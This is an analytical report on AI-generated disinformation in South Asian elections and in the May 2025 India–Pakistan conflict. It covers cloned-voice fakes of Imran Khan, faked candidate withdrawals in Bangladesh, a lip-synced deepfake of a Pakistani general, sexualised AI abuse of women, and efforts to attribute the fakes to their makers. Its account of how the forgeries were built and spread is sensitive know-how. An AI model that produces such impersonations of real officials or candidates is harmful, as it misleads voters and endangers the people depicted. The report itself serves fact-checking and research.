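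Several videos followed within a day or so and worked in much the same way. Basharat Raja, a PTI-backed candidate, had posted a genuine statement on 1 February accusing the authorities of harassing his campaign. The forger kept most of it, but at 2 minutes 28 seconds the voice changes and Raja appears to say that he is boycotting the election on Khan's instructions. On polling day a Facebook profile named "Fact Check" posted a similar clip of Sher Afzal Marwat, a senior party figure. Soch Fact Check traced the pictures to television footage from 29 January, in which Marwat was asking people to vote for a colleague. Other fakes showed Rehana Dar, a candidate in Sialkot, and Khan's legal spokesman, Naeem Haider Panjutha.

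Fact-checkers could debunk the two videos by finding the original footage, but Khan's audio, like the alleged bitcoin calls in Maharashtra, had no original. Soch Fact Check said only that it was "likely" AI-generated, and a detector used in *AI Voice Clone Of Imran Khan Falsely Claims He Is Boycotting Polls* (Gandhi, 2024) put the chance at 59 per cent. Even a perfect detector would have been little use, because Khan's authorised messages were synthetic too, and voters needed to know whether he had approved the words. PTI settled the question by denying the boycott on its official account, and Khan's account posted a genuine video, recorded before his arrest, in which he urged people to vote.

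PTI was both the main user of cloned speech in this election and the main target of the faked boycott calls, largely because its leader was in prison. Khan could not speak at rallies or appear on camera to deny a forgery, while rival leaders could speak in person and had little need of a clone. His supporters had also spent two months receiving real messages from him in a slightly robotic voice over old footage, so a forged message in the same form did not look out of place.

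The Supreme Court had made matters worse on 13 January by upholding the removal of PTI's symbol, the cricket bat. Ballot symbols help voters who cannot read, and 60 million Pakistanis are illiterate, according to The Nation. PTI's candidates had to stand as independents with symbols that officials assigned. Marwat's was a flamingo. One candidate who stood in three constituencies had a bowl, a laptop and a hookah, according to Soch Fact Check. Voters therefore had to find out, often online, who Khan's candidate was, and without a shared symbol it was harder to check a rumour that the candidate had pulled out.

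Other parties were also targeted, mostly with cruder material. Business Recorder's *Fractious Pakistan poll fertile ground for disinformation* (2024) describes how old footage was presented as a new election boycott by Nawaz Sharif, Khan's main rival. The footage dated from 2007, when he had pledged to sit out an election. Digital Rights Foundation's *DRF highlights disinformation on platforms during 2024 elections in new report* (2024) summarises a sample of posts in which 76 pieces of gendered disinformation targeted Sharif's party and 61 targeted PTI.

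PTI blamed the authorities for the boycott audio, but the fact-checkers did not trace any of the clips to their makers. The fakes do not seem to have done much damage. Marwat won his seat with almost 118,000 votes.

### Deepfakes and invented voters in Bangladesh

Bangladesh had voted a month earlier, on 7 January 2024. The main opposition party, the Bangladesh Nationalist Party (BNP), boycotted the election, so Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina's Awami League was certain to win. Forgers still targeted the opposition. A fake Facebook video showed Tarique Rahman, the BNP's exiled leader, arguing that the party should keep quiet about Israel's offensive in Gaza to please the United States. That position would have been very damaging in a country where more than 90 per cent of people are Muslim. Other fakes showed a female politician in a bikini and an invented newsreader accusing the United States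 of stirring up riots.

The Financial Times found that pro-government outlets in Bangladesh had promoted AI disinformation. VOA described its use as heavy, but Aman, in *How disinformation played during the Bangladesh national election*, judged that it was not widespread. Aman works at Dismislab, a Bangladeshi fact-checking and research group that monitored the campaign daily. Most of the false claims he lists relied on old footage, hacked accounts or forged quotations.

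A student-led uprising overthrew Hasina in the summer of 2024, and she fled to India. Her party could not stand in the next election, on 12 February 2026, and the BNP's chief rival was Jamaat-e-Islami, the largest Islamist party. The BNP won by a landslide and Rahman became prime minister. The EU Election Observation Mission's *Preliminary Statement* (2026) called the election credible and competently managed.

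AI had become much more common by Bangladesh's 2026 election. For *2026 election misinformation trends* (Raso 2026), Dismislab pooled the work of nine fact-checking organisations, which debunked 1,185 false political claims between 11 December 2025 and 20 February 2026. Of these, 528 directly concerned the election, and about 12 per cent of those involved AI. The equivalent share at BOOM during India's 2024 campaign was under 5 per cent, although the two counts come from different organisations and years. More than half of the Bangladeshi cases were "photocards", graphics that imitate a news outlet's design and usually carry a made-up headline or quotation, and anyone with basic image-editing software can produce them.

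In December 2025 a gunman shot Osman Hadi, a prominent activist from Bangladesh's 2024 uprising. Days later a photograph appeared to show the alleged gunman having tea with Shadik Kayem, a student leader at Dhaka University. Global Voices' *How artificial intelligence and synthetic reality shaped Bangladesh's 2026 election* (2026) reports that FactWatch, a Bangladeshi fact-checking organisation, found the image was AI-generated. Other fakes showed Muhammad Yunus, the interim leader, postponing the election, and Mahathir Mohamad, Malaysia's former prime minister, endorsing Hasina.

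Fact-checkers' tallies miss most of the AI content in this campaign because they count only claims that someone has debunked. For *Unlabeled AI-generated media floods election campaigns as platforms fail to enforce rules*, Islam and Abrar collected everything posted by 21 Facebook pages and their linked YouTube and TikTok accounts from 1 to 15 January 2026, and found more than 800 AI videos. Most showed people who do not exist. An old man in a market promised to vote for the BNP because it would give him welfare cards. A policewoman in uniform said that foreign powers wanted Jamaat in office. Small children praised Rahman, and a Hindu woman recommended driving BNP canvassers away with brooms.

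Such videos are hard to fact-check because an invented shopkeeper's support for Jamaat is neither true nor false. The videos mislead by giving the impression that a real shopkeeper holds this view. Under two of them, many users replied as if to a real person, and one thanked the old man, calling him "uncle".

Labels were missing from 60 per cent of the videos on Facebook, about 94 per cent of those on YouTube and all 50 of those on TikTok. Facebook's label appeared only in its main app, not on its website or in Facebook Lite, a stripped-down version of the app. Bangladesh's election code banned the use of AI "with dishonest intent", which an Election Commission official took to mean spreading false information. Jyotirmoy Barua, a Supreme Court lawyer, thought the rule was too vague and wanted compulsory labels, which India had already introduced.

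Islam and Abrar interviewed an administrator of three of the pages, who wanted an Islamic party in power and had no direct financial motive, but acknowledged that the pages earned money. Islam and Abrar did not establish that any party had commissioned the videos. A single page, Uttorbongo Television, posted 35 videos for Jamaat, according to The Daily Star's *They look like voters. They're AI* (2026). Dawn's *Bangladesh election* (2026) reported on the eve of the vote that, among Facebook pages spreading disinformation, pro-Jamaat pages were the most numerous and drew the most engagement. Jamaat still lost heavily, so either the videos persuaded few people or they could not make up for the party's other weaknesses.

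### India in Bangladesh's campaign

India was a convenient target in 2026 because it had sheltered Hasina since her fall. One synthetic image showed Ajit Doval, India's national security adviser, at a secret meeting in Delhi with the Bangladeshi activist Pinaki Bhattacharya and the politician Krishna Nandi. Global Voices reports that no such meeting took place. The image offered apparent evidence to people who already suspected Indian interference.

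False material also came from India, much of it about Bangladesh's Hindu minority. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate, a US think tank, tracked more than 700,000 posts on X alleging a "Hindu genocide" in Bangladesh between August 2024 and January 2026, and traced over 90 per cent of them to India. AFP's *'Flood' of disinformation ahead of Bangladesh election* (2026) found no evidence that the Indian government had organised the posts. India's foreign ministry said it had recorded a "disturbing pattern" of attacks on minorities by extremists.

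Attacks on minorities did happen in Bangladesh. Police logged 645 incidents involving members of minorities in 2025 and classified 12 per cent as sectarian, though the interim government had obvious reasons to prefer a low number. The 700,000 posts described violence on a far larger scale, and most were presumably ordinary text or footage. Synthetic clips added invented personal testimony. In one that AFP's fact-checkers debunked, a computer-generated Hindu woman said that Hindus who opposed Jamaat would face exile to India. A forged photocard attributed the same threat to Jamaat's leader, Shafiqur Rahman.

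A voter in Dhaka and a nationalist in Delhi could therefore each find fabricated evidence against the other's country, a year after similar material had circulated while India and Pakistan were fighting.

### Sri Lanka and Nepal

There is far less evidence from Sri Lanka's 2024 elections. Before the presidential vote of 21 September, a video circulated with a cloned voice of Donald Trump endorsing Anura Kumara Dissanayake, who went on to win. Fact Crescendo Sri Lanka's *Election Misinformation* debunked it. In Daily Mirror's *AI generated election related videos*, a source familiar with the Election Commission's monitoring said that doctored videos of candidates were circulating, some of them comic, but that the commission had seen no well-organised campaign against any one candidate. The source also said the commission lacked the tools to debunk AI videos. False claims also spread without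 AI during the final silence period, such as a rumour that two politicians had left the country.

Nepal held its election on 5 March 2026, six months after youth-led protests brought down the government of K. P. Sharma Oli. Supporters of Oli's party shared what looked like drone photographs of an enormous rally, and senior leaders reposted them, claiming that more than 500,000 people had attended. The Nepali site TechPana found that the pictures had been made with ChatGPT. Police put the real crowd at under 5,000, according to Dawn's *AI disinformation turns Nepal elections into 'digital battleground'* (2026). TikTok also removed a more conventional deepfake, a video in which Gagan Thapa, the leader of the Nepali Congress party, appeared to ask people to vote for a rival party.

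In Nepal, one campaign may have dismissed a genuine video as fake. The clip showed Balendra Shah, a parliamentary candidate, shoving members of his own party at a campaign event. Supporters at first admired it as a sign of firm leadership, but when opinion turned, Shah's team said the video was a deepfake, according to Satyal. This sequence does not prove that the clip was genuine, but it is what one would expect of a politician trying to exploit the liar's dividend, the ability to dismiss real evidence as fake.

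Cross-border influence was modest. Posts calling for the return of Nepal's Hindu monarchy spread in India, and a researcher told AFP that far-right Hindu supporters there had amplified them. NepalFactCheck published 60 fact-checks in the month before the vote and eight on polling day, and said it had no conclusive evidence of any effect on the results, according to Poynter (2026).

### Fake withdrawals as voting begins

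Bangladesh has had fakes similar to Pakistan's faked boycotts, but aimed at single constituencies. On the morning of 7 January 2024, during polling, a video spread in which Abdullah Nahid Nigar, an independent candidate in the northern constituency of Gaibandha-1, seemed to withdraw and ask her supporters to vote for Shamim Haider Patwari of the Jatiya Party. The forger had animated a still photograph from her Facebook profile and added a computer-generated voice. Raso showed the same day, in *Fake News of Candidate withdrawing from election circulated on Facebook*, that the lips did not match the words and the voice was nothing like hers.

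The video was poor, but its story was plausible because Awami League had already withdrawn its candidate from that seat under a deal with the Jatiya Party. The caption described Nigar as "respecting the decision of the honorable Prime Minister", and commenters wrote "Good news" and "Good action taken". A near-identical video showed Beauty Begum, an independent in Bogura-2, where Awami League was also not standing. Aman found that the Facebook pages behind the two videos had opened on the same day and that the scripts were very similar, which points to one operator.

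Nigar won, but Begum lost by fewer than 3,000 votes. BOOM (2024) thought it might be impossible to establish what part the fake had played. It could have changed the result if it led about 1,500 of Begum's supporters to vote for the winner instead, or about 3,000 to stay at home. The two constituencies had roughly 720,000 voters between them.

Timing matters more than quality for a fake like this. Suppose polls are open for eight hours, votes arrive evenly, and a correction reaches everyone two hours after the fake. A quarter of the votes are cast between the fake and the correction. If one in ten of the candidate's supporters who vote in those two hours has seen and believed the fake, the candidate loses 2.5 per cent of their vote. If the correction arrives before the polls open, the loss is close to nothing. In practice no correction reaches everyone, and the two Facebook pages that carried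 Nigar's denials had about 4,000 and 6,500 likes.

False claims that candidates had withdrawn returned in 2026 on a larger scale. On the eve of the vote, an AI video showed Ataur Rahman Khan Angur, an independent in Narayanganj-2, withdrawing in favour of the BNP's candidate, Nazrul Islam Azad. Angur denied it in several videos of his own. Then a Facebook group announced that Azad had withdrawn in favour of Angur. Another AI video falsely showed Samiran Dewan withdrawing in Khagrachhari. Similar rumours about other candidates spread as plain text or photocards, often through verified pages, according to Rahman's *Night of rumours*. One of these candidates called a press conference and another went live on Facebook to say he was still running.

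Most of the last-minute false claims did not use AI. The nine fact-checking organisations recorded 95 false election claims in the 48 hours of legally required campaign silence, against 11 or 12 a day during the campaign. Only 11 of the 150 AI fakes they logged over the whole period appeared in those two days, possibly because a false written claim is quicker to produce than a video.

A faked candidate withdrawal is the closest parallel in these elections to a forged order or surrender in a military crisis. Both attribute a decision to the one person entitled to make it, when others must act within hours and cannot undo what they do. The quickest remedy in both cases is a denial from that person, who must be reachable. But commanders, unlike voters, have radar and intelligence reports as well as social media, and their decisions pass through a chain of command.

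Candidates who were free and online could answer fakes quickly, but Pakistan's polling day in 2024 shows how easily that can fail. The authorities suspended mobile phone and data services during voting, citing security after bombings killed 28 people the day before. Faked boycott announcements were already circulating, and one journalist told VOA that the internet cuts made it harder for the media to debunk them.

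## What synthetic media circulated during the India–Pakistan fighting of May 2025?

The first fakes appeared within hours of the Pahalgam attack of 22 April 2025, two weeks before India's strikes. Pakistani accounts and supporters of Khalistan, a proposed separate Sikh state, posted AI-generated pictures of corpses and militants on X and Telegram as if they were photographs of the attack. *Digital Aftershocks* (Agarwal, 2025) reports that some of the bodies were distorted and some pictures had traces of a generator's watermark. One picture showed a supposed "martyr" of The Resistance Front, the group that first claimed the attack.

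Other images were openly artificial. Users mourned the dead with drawings in the style of Japan's Studio Ghibli, including weeping widows and the Hindu god Krishna fighting the gunmen. Agarwal thinks these drawings still implied that a whole religious community was to blame. He also describes false videos of a soldier's grieving widow and of dissent inside the Indian Army, and lists "fake military transmissions" among the early material. He gives no examples of the transmissions, so it is unclear whether AI produced any of them or whether they contained orders.

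Much of the false material from those weeks was recycled footage, Deccan Herald noted. For example, several Indian channels broadcast a video of a couple dancing on a Kashmiri hillside and said it showed the last moments of two of the victims. The couple posted the next day that they were alive.

### A threat from Trump

On 1 May an Instagram account posted a video in which Donald Trump seemed to say that he wanted peace, but that if Pakistan attacked, "I will support India, erase Pakistan and warn China". Schenk (2025), in *AI Clip Of Trump Saying He Will 'Erase Pakistan'*, traced the footage to a speech Trump gave as a candidate at an Economic Club of New York lunch in 2016. The voice was AI-generated. Trump mentioned neither India nor Pakistan in the original speech, according to Williams (2025), in *Trump did not threaten Pakistan during NY speech*.

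In one of several versions, Trump promised to "destroy Pakistan" because Modi was his friend. BOOM found that its maker had added a cloned voice to footage of the February 2019 National Prayer Breakfast. The clip was short, which made it hard for some detection tools to assess, but most rated the voice as a probable clone.

Trump had in fact called the Pahalgam attack "despicable" and expressed support for India's counter-terrorism measures, while urging a peaceful settlement over Kashmir. The forgers kept the sympathy for India but replaced the call for peace with a threat to destroy Pakistan. An Indian viewer who had heard only the sympathetic remarks would have found the clip easy to believe.

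### The Chaudhry clip

Lieutenant General Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, who heads the Pakistani military's media wing, ISPR, briefed the press throughout the crisis. On 8 May, the day after India's first strikes, a video spread in which he appeared to admit that Pakistan had lost two JF-17 fighter jets. Indian viewers could cite the video against Pakistan's claim that it had shot down several Indian jets.

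The fullest version lasts 1 minute 37 seconds. Chaudhry speaks mostly in English, with some sentences in Urdu. He thanks the journalists for coming, says that Pakistan wants to be transparent about Operation Sindoor, and describes intense fighting along the "eastern corridor". He then says, "We regret to confirm that two JF-17 aircraft were lost during active duty." In Urdu he calls this an emotional blow and not just a matter of numbers. He reports military casualties and damage to civilian infrastructure, prays for the families of the dead and mentions "significant tactical shifts" in "the Pahalgam axis". In the rest of the recording he appeals for peace, saying that Pakistan does not believe in war and that its opponents should "choose dialogue over aggression". The recording breaks off partway through an Urdu sentence about how hard the path to peace is.

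The wording alone was suspicious, because a Pakistani general had little reason to use India's name for the Indian attack, and no Pakistani troops were fighting at Pahalgam.

Accounts differ on where the footage in the forged Chaudhry video came from. The Express Tribune's *No, DG ISPR did not admit loss of JF-17 jets* (2025), a Pakistani fact-check, says the forger spliced false material into Chaudhry's news conference of 8 May, using a shot of the audience to hide the join. *Missiles and misinformation* (2025), from ISD, a London-based institute that studies extremism and disinformation, says the footage dated from 2024.

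ISD is right. Chatterjee, in *Video Of Pakistan Admitting To Losing Two Fighter Jets Is A Deepfake*, matched the room and the journalists to a press conference of 27 December 2024. So did Alt News, an Indian fact-checking site, which found the original on ISPR's YouTube channel. The journalists shown taking notes 39 seconds into the video are those who attended in December, in the same clothes and seats. Soch Fact Check looked through ISPR's press conferences since the Pahalgam attack and found none that matched. The Express Tribune seems to have assumed that the footage was new, but it was right that Chaudhry had made no such admission. At the real conference on 8 May, he said Pakistan had shot down 25 Israeli-made Harop drones.

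The clip is a lip-synced deepfake with a cloned voice. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Chatterjee that his models "convincingly" flagged the voice as AI-generated. He also found clear mismatches between the mouth and the sound. A detector that Alt News used gave a 99 per cent probability that the audio was AI-generated but only 3 per cent for the pictures, as one would expect if the forger had altered little besides the mouth. Newschecker, another Indian fact-checker, ran the audio through ElevenLabs' own detection tool, which gave a 98 per cent probability that ElevenLabs had generated it. Imran Khan's party had used the same company's software to clone his voice.

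The language was a clearer sign that the clip was fake. Alam (2025) pointed out in *Pakistan's General admits to losing two JF-17 fighter jets* that Chaudhry had spoken only Urdu in December. In the Urdu parts of the fake, his accent and tone were wrong. Nighat Dad, the Pakistani lawyer who founded the Digital Rights Foundation, called the lip-sync "nearly perfect" in Hogan's *Misinformation war rages online amid India-Pakistan tensions* (2025), and said the only giveaways were the dialect and "some words that Indians typically mispronounce in Urdu".

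Dad did not list the words, but the transcripts include candidates such as *nuqsaan* (loss) and *tahaffuz* (protection). Spoken Hindi and Urdu share most everyday vocabulary, but many Hindi speakers pronounce the Urdu *q* as *k* and *z* as *j*. A voice model trained mainly on Hindi speech would tend to make such mistakes, and so would a Hindi speaker reading the script for voice conversion. The accent therefore suggests that Indian speech was used somewhere in the process, but it does not identify the maker. It also made the fake much easier for Pakistanis to detect than for Indians, who would have found the pronunciation familiar.

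### How the clip reached newspapers and television

The clip circulated on X, WhatsApp, Facebook and Instagram, and the most popular copy on X had more than 800,000 views within a week. Those who shared it included the journalist Harsh Vardhan Tripathi, the television channel Sudarshan News and the Hindu nationalist influencer Chandan Sharma, according to *Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War* (Khan, Raj and Khan, 2025), a study for the US think tank Center for the Study of Organized Hate (CSOH).

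The Jaipur Dialogues, a Hindu nationalist outlet, shared the clip on YouTube. On 8 May it had told its followers on X: "If the news damages Pakistan — true or false — amplify it." According to Global Voices, the same post advised them to bury news that harmed India, even if it was true. This does not prove that the outlet knew this clip was false.

Established news outlets repeated the claim the same day. News18 Bangla, a Bengali-language channel, broadcast part of the video as Pakistani confirmation. *The Times of India* ran the headline "Pakistan admits India shot down 2 of its JK-17 jets", misnaming the JF-17. *The Statesman* and the *Free Press Journal* published similar stories. Alt News found that the *Times* later rewrote its headline and text, and that the other three outlets removed theirs.

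Soch Fact Check became suspicious of the clip because neither Pakistan's state broadcaster nor any local channel had shown the supposed press conference. A real admission of this kind would have led the news in both countries. One X user who had shared the clip nonetheless included two JF-17s in a running tally of Pakistani losses, alongside an F-16, missiles and more than 30 drones.

### A ruined stadium and a "captured" pilot

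Other fakes showed events that had not happened. One AI-generated image showed the cricket stadium in Rawalpindi, the city where Pakistan's army has its headquarters, in ruins after an Indian strike. It had millions of views and was among the most widely seen fakes of the crisis. Another was shared with the claim that a drone had hit the stadium.

Pakistani accounts posted AI-generated scenes of Pakistan winning battles. In *Conflict in the Age of Algorithms*, a study for the Digital Rights Foundation, Khan, Khan and colleagues (2026) found many of these on YouTube, some with women as the Pakistani pilots. Another, on Facebook, showed Indian soldiers, including women, surrendering to Pakistani troops.

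According to the CSOH study, the longest-running use of AI on the Pakistani side concerned Squadron Leader Shivangi Singh of the Indian Air Force. Pakistani accounts claimed that her jet had crashed and that Pakistani forces had captured her after she ejected, and users made AI images and videos of her in custody. By 9 May the Indian government had denied that Pakistan held any woman pilot, and officials on both sides eventually rejected the story.

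A lot of this material was sexual. On X, Facebook and Instagram, users described Indian women as *maal-e-ghanimat*, a term in Islamic law for the spoils of war. On YouTube and TikTok, they tagged AI videos with *suhaag raat* ("wedding night"), and some wrote of "Operation Suhaag Raat", a pun on India's Operation Sindoor. Sindoor is the red powder that many married Hindu women wear in the parting of their hair, and India chose the name because the Pahalgam gunmen had widowed so many women. Some clips showed Pakistani pilots removing sindoor from Indian women. Others showed Pakistani airmen comforting weeping Indian women soldiers.

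One recurring scene had a Pakistani pilot offering a captured Indian pilot a cup of tea. The scene referred to 2019, when Pakistan shot down and captured an Indian pilot, and footage of him drinking tea in custody became a national joke in Pakistan.

Khan and colleagues at the Digital Rights Foundation reviewed about 1,100 posts, focusing on public material in English and Urdu. Their sample is good evidence that the videos existed and of what they contained, but not of how common they were or how many women they targeted. The foundation is Pakistani, so it had no partisan reason to exaggerate abuse by Pakistanis.

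The abuse came from both sides. The same study found sexualised AI images of women from both countries. Indian accounts also made AI satire showing Pakistani politicians begging for water after India suspended the Indus Waters Treaty, and videos of a muscular, heroic Modi.

### Apologies and a ceasefire

Fakes of a leader conceding came from both sides. In one, Pakistan's prime minister, Shehbaz Sharif, appeared to admit defeat. According to the CSOH study, the fake's maker combined AI face mapping with a cloned voice and imitated Sharif's manner of speaking and usual background.

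AI-generated videos also showed Modi, the home minister Amit Shah and the foreign minister S. Jaishankar separately admitting defeat and apologising to Pakistan. *AI Videos Of PM Modi, Amit Shah & Jaishankar Apologising To Pakistan* (Chowdhury, 2025) debunked all three on 12 May. The Jaishankar video was the first to attract official attention, when PIB Fact Check, the Indian government's fact-checking unit, declared it AI-generated on 10 May, the day of the ceasefire. According to Republic's *Jaishankar 'Apology' Video Is Fake* (2025), Pakistani accounts had shared it widely.

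Sources differ on whom Jaishankar was supposed to be apologising to. Republic says he apologised to Indians, while Chowdhury says the ministers apologised to Pakistan. Factly, an Indian fact-checking site, says only that they apologised for launching Operation Sindoor. More than one version may have circulated.

*The Digital Frontier* (Sagar and Mahajan, 2025), an India Today article, calls the Chaudhry clip "a counter-strike of sorts" to the Jaishankar video. The dates do not clearly support this, since the Chaudhry clip was circulating on 8 May and PIB's warning about the Jaishankar video came on 10 May. The Jaishankar video may have circulated for some time before the warning, but the article does not give the date it was first posted. It also does not show that the maker of one fake had seen the other. Both sides had the same tools and an obvious motive, so either could have made its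 fake without the other's example.

After the ceasefire, the subject of the fakes shifted to who had won. Several X accounts posted an AI image of Modi directing Pakistan's army chief, Asim Munir, to sign the ceasefire agreement. No such ceremony took place. The two countries' directors general of military operations had agreed to the ceasefire by telephone.

Fake videos of Trump also circulated in support of both sides. One X user posted a video with AI-generated narration in which Trump supported the ceasefire because of India's military success. In a TikTok post of 11 May, he praised Pakistan's air force and said that India had "humiliated itself". The mouth movements were obviously wrong, according to Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Trump Praising Pakistan's Air Force, Mocking 'Humiliated' India* (2025). Later that month, another fake showed him accusing India of breaking the ceasefire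 with a drone attack on Pakistani civilians. Full Fact's *Video of Donald Trump talking about India and Pakistan is a deepfake* (2025) traced the footage to a 2020 clip.

Pakistani accounts also shared an AI-generated image that purported to show Britain's *Daily Telegraph* calling Pakistan's air force the "king of the skies". Ishaq Dar, Pakistan's deputy prime minister and foreign minister, cited the supposed article, which the Pakistani newspaper *Dawn* exposed as fake.

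### Did a cloned army chief order a retreat?

*India's Joint Strategy to Counter Pakistan's Malign Propaganda during 'Operation Sindoor'*, a paper by Shekhar for the Indian military think tank CENJOWS, says that AI-generated audio imitated the voice of India's army chief, "falsely urging battalion retreats", and was quickly exposed. The paper devotes two sentences to the claim. If this is true, somebody faked calls to retreat as well as admissions and apologies.

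The claim has no known corroboration. Shekhar does not quote the audio or say when it appeared, which platform carried it, which units it addressed or who exposed it. No fact-checker or news outlet appears to have published the recording, a transcript or a debunking. His paper later lists nine pieces of Pakistani disinformation from the crisis, including video game footage and a false report about a port, but the audio is not among them.

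His reference does not help. The endnote gives the headline "Fake Audio Mimicking Army Chief Sparks Panic" and attributes it to *The Economic Times* of 9 May. But an earlier endnote gives the same web address for a different article, and the wording of the address matches that article's headline. He may have pasted the wrong address next to a real article, or a chatbot may have invented the headline. Several links in his endnotes carry a tag that ChatGPT adds to addresses it supplies, and the paper includes a graph of fake and real news that lists its source as "AI". Another endnote, for a claim about India's air defences, gives the title of a film trailer.

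The lack of published evidence is not decisive on its own, since an army might well keep quiet about a forged order that had reached its troops. But secrecy does not fit Shekhar's account, because the headline he cites describes public panic. He also uses the incident to argue that India needs a permanent joint command for digital warfare, which gives him a reason to repeat a dramatic story without checking it.

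A documented deepfake of the army chief, General Upendra Dwivedi, showed him admitting the loss of more than 250 soldiers, but not giving an order. The Week (2025) reported in late July that PIB Fact Check had identified the video as AI-generated.

Other stories that Indian troops were giving up positions circulated during the fighting. Pakistan's information minister, Atta Tarar, announced on 8 May that Indian posts on the Line of Control had raised white flags. Many X accounts repeated a similar claim about a place called Chumar, in almost identical words. Shekhar himself mentions a rumour in Rajouri, a border district, that soldiers were abandoning their bunkers. The report of cloned audio could have grown out of such rumours, but there is no evidence that it did. The alleged retreat order is so far unsupported.

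### What the fakes were meant to achieve

Most of the people who made the fakes are unidentified, so their aims have to be inferred from the fakes' content and language and from who shared them. Some fakes served more than one purpose.

| Effect sought | Favouring India | Favouring Pakistan |
|---|---|---|
| Morale at home | The ruined stadium; Modi making Munir sign | AI battles won by Pakistani pilots |
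| Humiliation of the enemy | Chaudhry admitting losses; Sharif conceding defeat; politicians begging for water | Modi, Shah and Jaishankar apologising; the "captured" pilot |
| False orders | None documented | The cloned army chief, alleged but uncorroborated |
| False support from abroad | Trump threatening to "erase Pakistan" | Trump praising Pakistan's air force; the *Telegraph* page |

Synthetic media often aimed both to humiliate the enemy and to raise morale at home. Dad thought the Chaudhry clip was meant to undermine Pakistani morale as well as to inflate an Indian victory, and she believed it had worked. Its content fits the second aim better, because the speech was mostly in English and its Urdu sounded Indian, which Pakistanis were best placed to notice. The clip did reach Pakistan, where a reader sent it to Soch Fact Check on WhatsApp, but the accounts and newsrooms that promoted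 it were Indian and presented it as good news.

The sexualised videos also seem to have been aimed at the makers' own side, since India has banned TikTok since 2020 and videos posted there would have reached few people in India. They did not need to deceive anyone. A viewer who knew that a weeping pilot was computer-generated could still enjoy the insult, and the woman whose face it used was still a victim. In this they resemble the openly artificial attack videos of India's 2024 election campaign, but the sexualised videos also threatened women with sexual violence.

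The fakes that worked only if people believed them were mostly statements by officials. A fake admission by Chaudhry was useful because viewers would treat it as evidence, and a fake threat by Trump was useful because Washington had mediated in earlier crises and might take a side. Forged orders are harder to use. An admission can influence anyone who sees it, but a retreat order has to reach soldiers who would act on it, and a public post on X is a poor way to reach them.

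## Who makes the cross-border fakes, and do they stop when the fighting stops?

On 21 November 2025, six months after the ceasefire, an Indian-built Tejas fighter crashed at the Dubai Air Show, killing its pilot. Within hours, a video was circulating on X that used a cloned voice to make it seem that the head of the Indian Air Force, Air Chief Marshal A. P. Singh, had criticised the government for bringing the Tejas into service.

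Most makers of the May fakes are still anonymous, and so is the maker of this one. To attribute a fake fully, an investigator has to find out which account posted it first, where its operator was, who (if anyone) employed the operator, and whether a government gave the orders. Published evidence often shows where an operator was but rarely who gave the orders. Governments often name a culprit without publishing their evidence.

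### A cluster of accounts in Pakistan

BOOM published the fullest investigation of fakes aimed at India after the ceasefire. Its journalists found that the same X accounts kept turning up among the synthetic posts they had debunked since the Pahalgam attack. *How AI-Driven Deepfakes Are Fueling Disinformation Against India On X* (Rebelo, Alphonso and Chowdhury, 2025) names four that appeared often in Indian fact-checks: @InsiderWB, @Baba_Thoka, @Hawkss_eye and @abubakarqassam. Other accounts, which also praised Pakistan's army and the prime minister's PML-N party, amplified their posts.

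The accounts mixed AI video with forged letters, invented quotations and fabricated news articles. Their main targets were India's top commanders. Forgers added cloned voices to videos of the commanders' public speeches, so that the commanders seemed to admit tactical errors, concede territory to China or accuse the government of using the army for politics. In November 2025 @Baba_Thoka posted a deepfake in which the army chief, General Upendra Dwivedi, said the army would cut the number of non-Hindu soldiers by more than half by 2028. Another account posted four deepfakes claiming that Sonam Wangchuk, a climate activist from Ladakh whom the government had jailed under a national security law, had died in custody. His wife told BOOM that she had visited him that day.

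In one story, deepfakes showed three Indian journalists reporting that leaders of the alliance governing Bihar had sent money to PTI, Imran Khan's party. Few Indian voters would care, but in Pakistan the story would make the main opposition party look like an Indian client. Together with the praise for the PML-N, this suggests that the operators favored a side in Pakistan's domestic politics.

Pamposh Raina, who heads an Indian team of deepfake analysts, told BOOM that some of the cloned voices used Urdu words. Like the Indian-sounding Urdu in the forged Chaudhry briefing, those words are a clue to where the clips came from but don't identify who made them.

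Rebelo and colleagues call the campaign coordinated because the accounts synchronized their posts, apparently unrelated accounts quickly amplified them, and some profiles posed as Indians, with pictures of the national flag and political slogans. They could not estimate how many accounts took part. Some posts disappeared after fact-checkers exposed them, a few central accounts periodically deleted their posts, and X suspended some accounts or withheld them in India. They say it is unclear who is behind the campaign.

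### What a location label can prove

The strongest evidence linking the cluster to Pakistan came from X. On the day of the Tejas crash, X began rolling out a feature called "About this account". According to Human Rights Watch's *X's Location Disclosure Undermines User Safety* (2025), it shows the country where an account was created, the country where it is now based, and any changes of username. The feature listed Pakistan as the location of accounts posing as Indian, including @akrittisharma, @TaraSharma02 and @Kussikhuelafn.

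BOOM published on 1 December, so its labels were at most ten days old, and early labels contained mistakes. X's head of product, Nikita Bier, put their accuracy at nearly 99.9 per cent by 24 November. But Euronews' *Based in Russia* (2025) reported that X had placed Euronews' own account in the United States, then moved it to France. Several Russian war bloggers who say they live in Russia appeared to be in Ireland, and X warned that one of them might be using a VPN, a service that routes a user's traffic through another country. Outsiders cannot see how X works out a location. X warns in a disclaimer, quoted in Axios (2025), that "recent travel or temporary relocation" can change the label.

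Even so, the labels are good evidence here. If X got one label in ten wrong, far more than Bier admits, and the errors were independent, all three of those accounts would be mislabelled only once in a thousand times. The errors might not be independent, since one operator using one VPN could make every label wrong in the same way. An Indian operator could also have posted through a Pakistani server to frame Pakistan. That is unlikely, because X announced the feature only in October 2025 and until then other users could not see an account's location. A Pakistani pretending to be Indian had more reason to hide their location than an Indian had to fake one.

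However, a label gives only a country, so the operator could be a soldier, a party worker, a patriotic student or somebody working for money. Indicator's *What investigators need to know about X's new "About this account" feature* points out that people in several countries have long run fake American political accounts for profit, and that X made this more attractive by paying users for viral posts. A Pakistani could earn money the same way from posts that enrage Indians.

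Indian politicians soon drew much larger conclusions. Amit Malviya, who runs the BJP's IT department, said the labels showed that many pro-Congress and "anti-Hindu" accounts were run from Pakistan, Bangladesh and elsewhere. According to Lokmat Times, he inferred "a coordinated global operation" against India. Foreign locations alone don't show that the accounts worked together or that Congress was involved.

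DFRAC, another Indian fact-checking outlet, also found accounts in Pakistan whose owners posed as Indians, and concluded that they formed an organised network. Yet its list includes an account whose owner claims to be in Japan and often abuses PML-N leaders. A network run for the Pakistani government seems unlikely to include an account that insults the governing party, so some of these accounts may be unconnected, apart from being in the same country.

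### Networks on both sides

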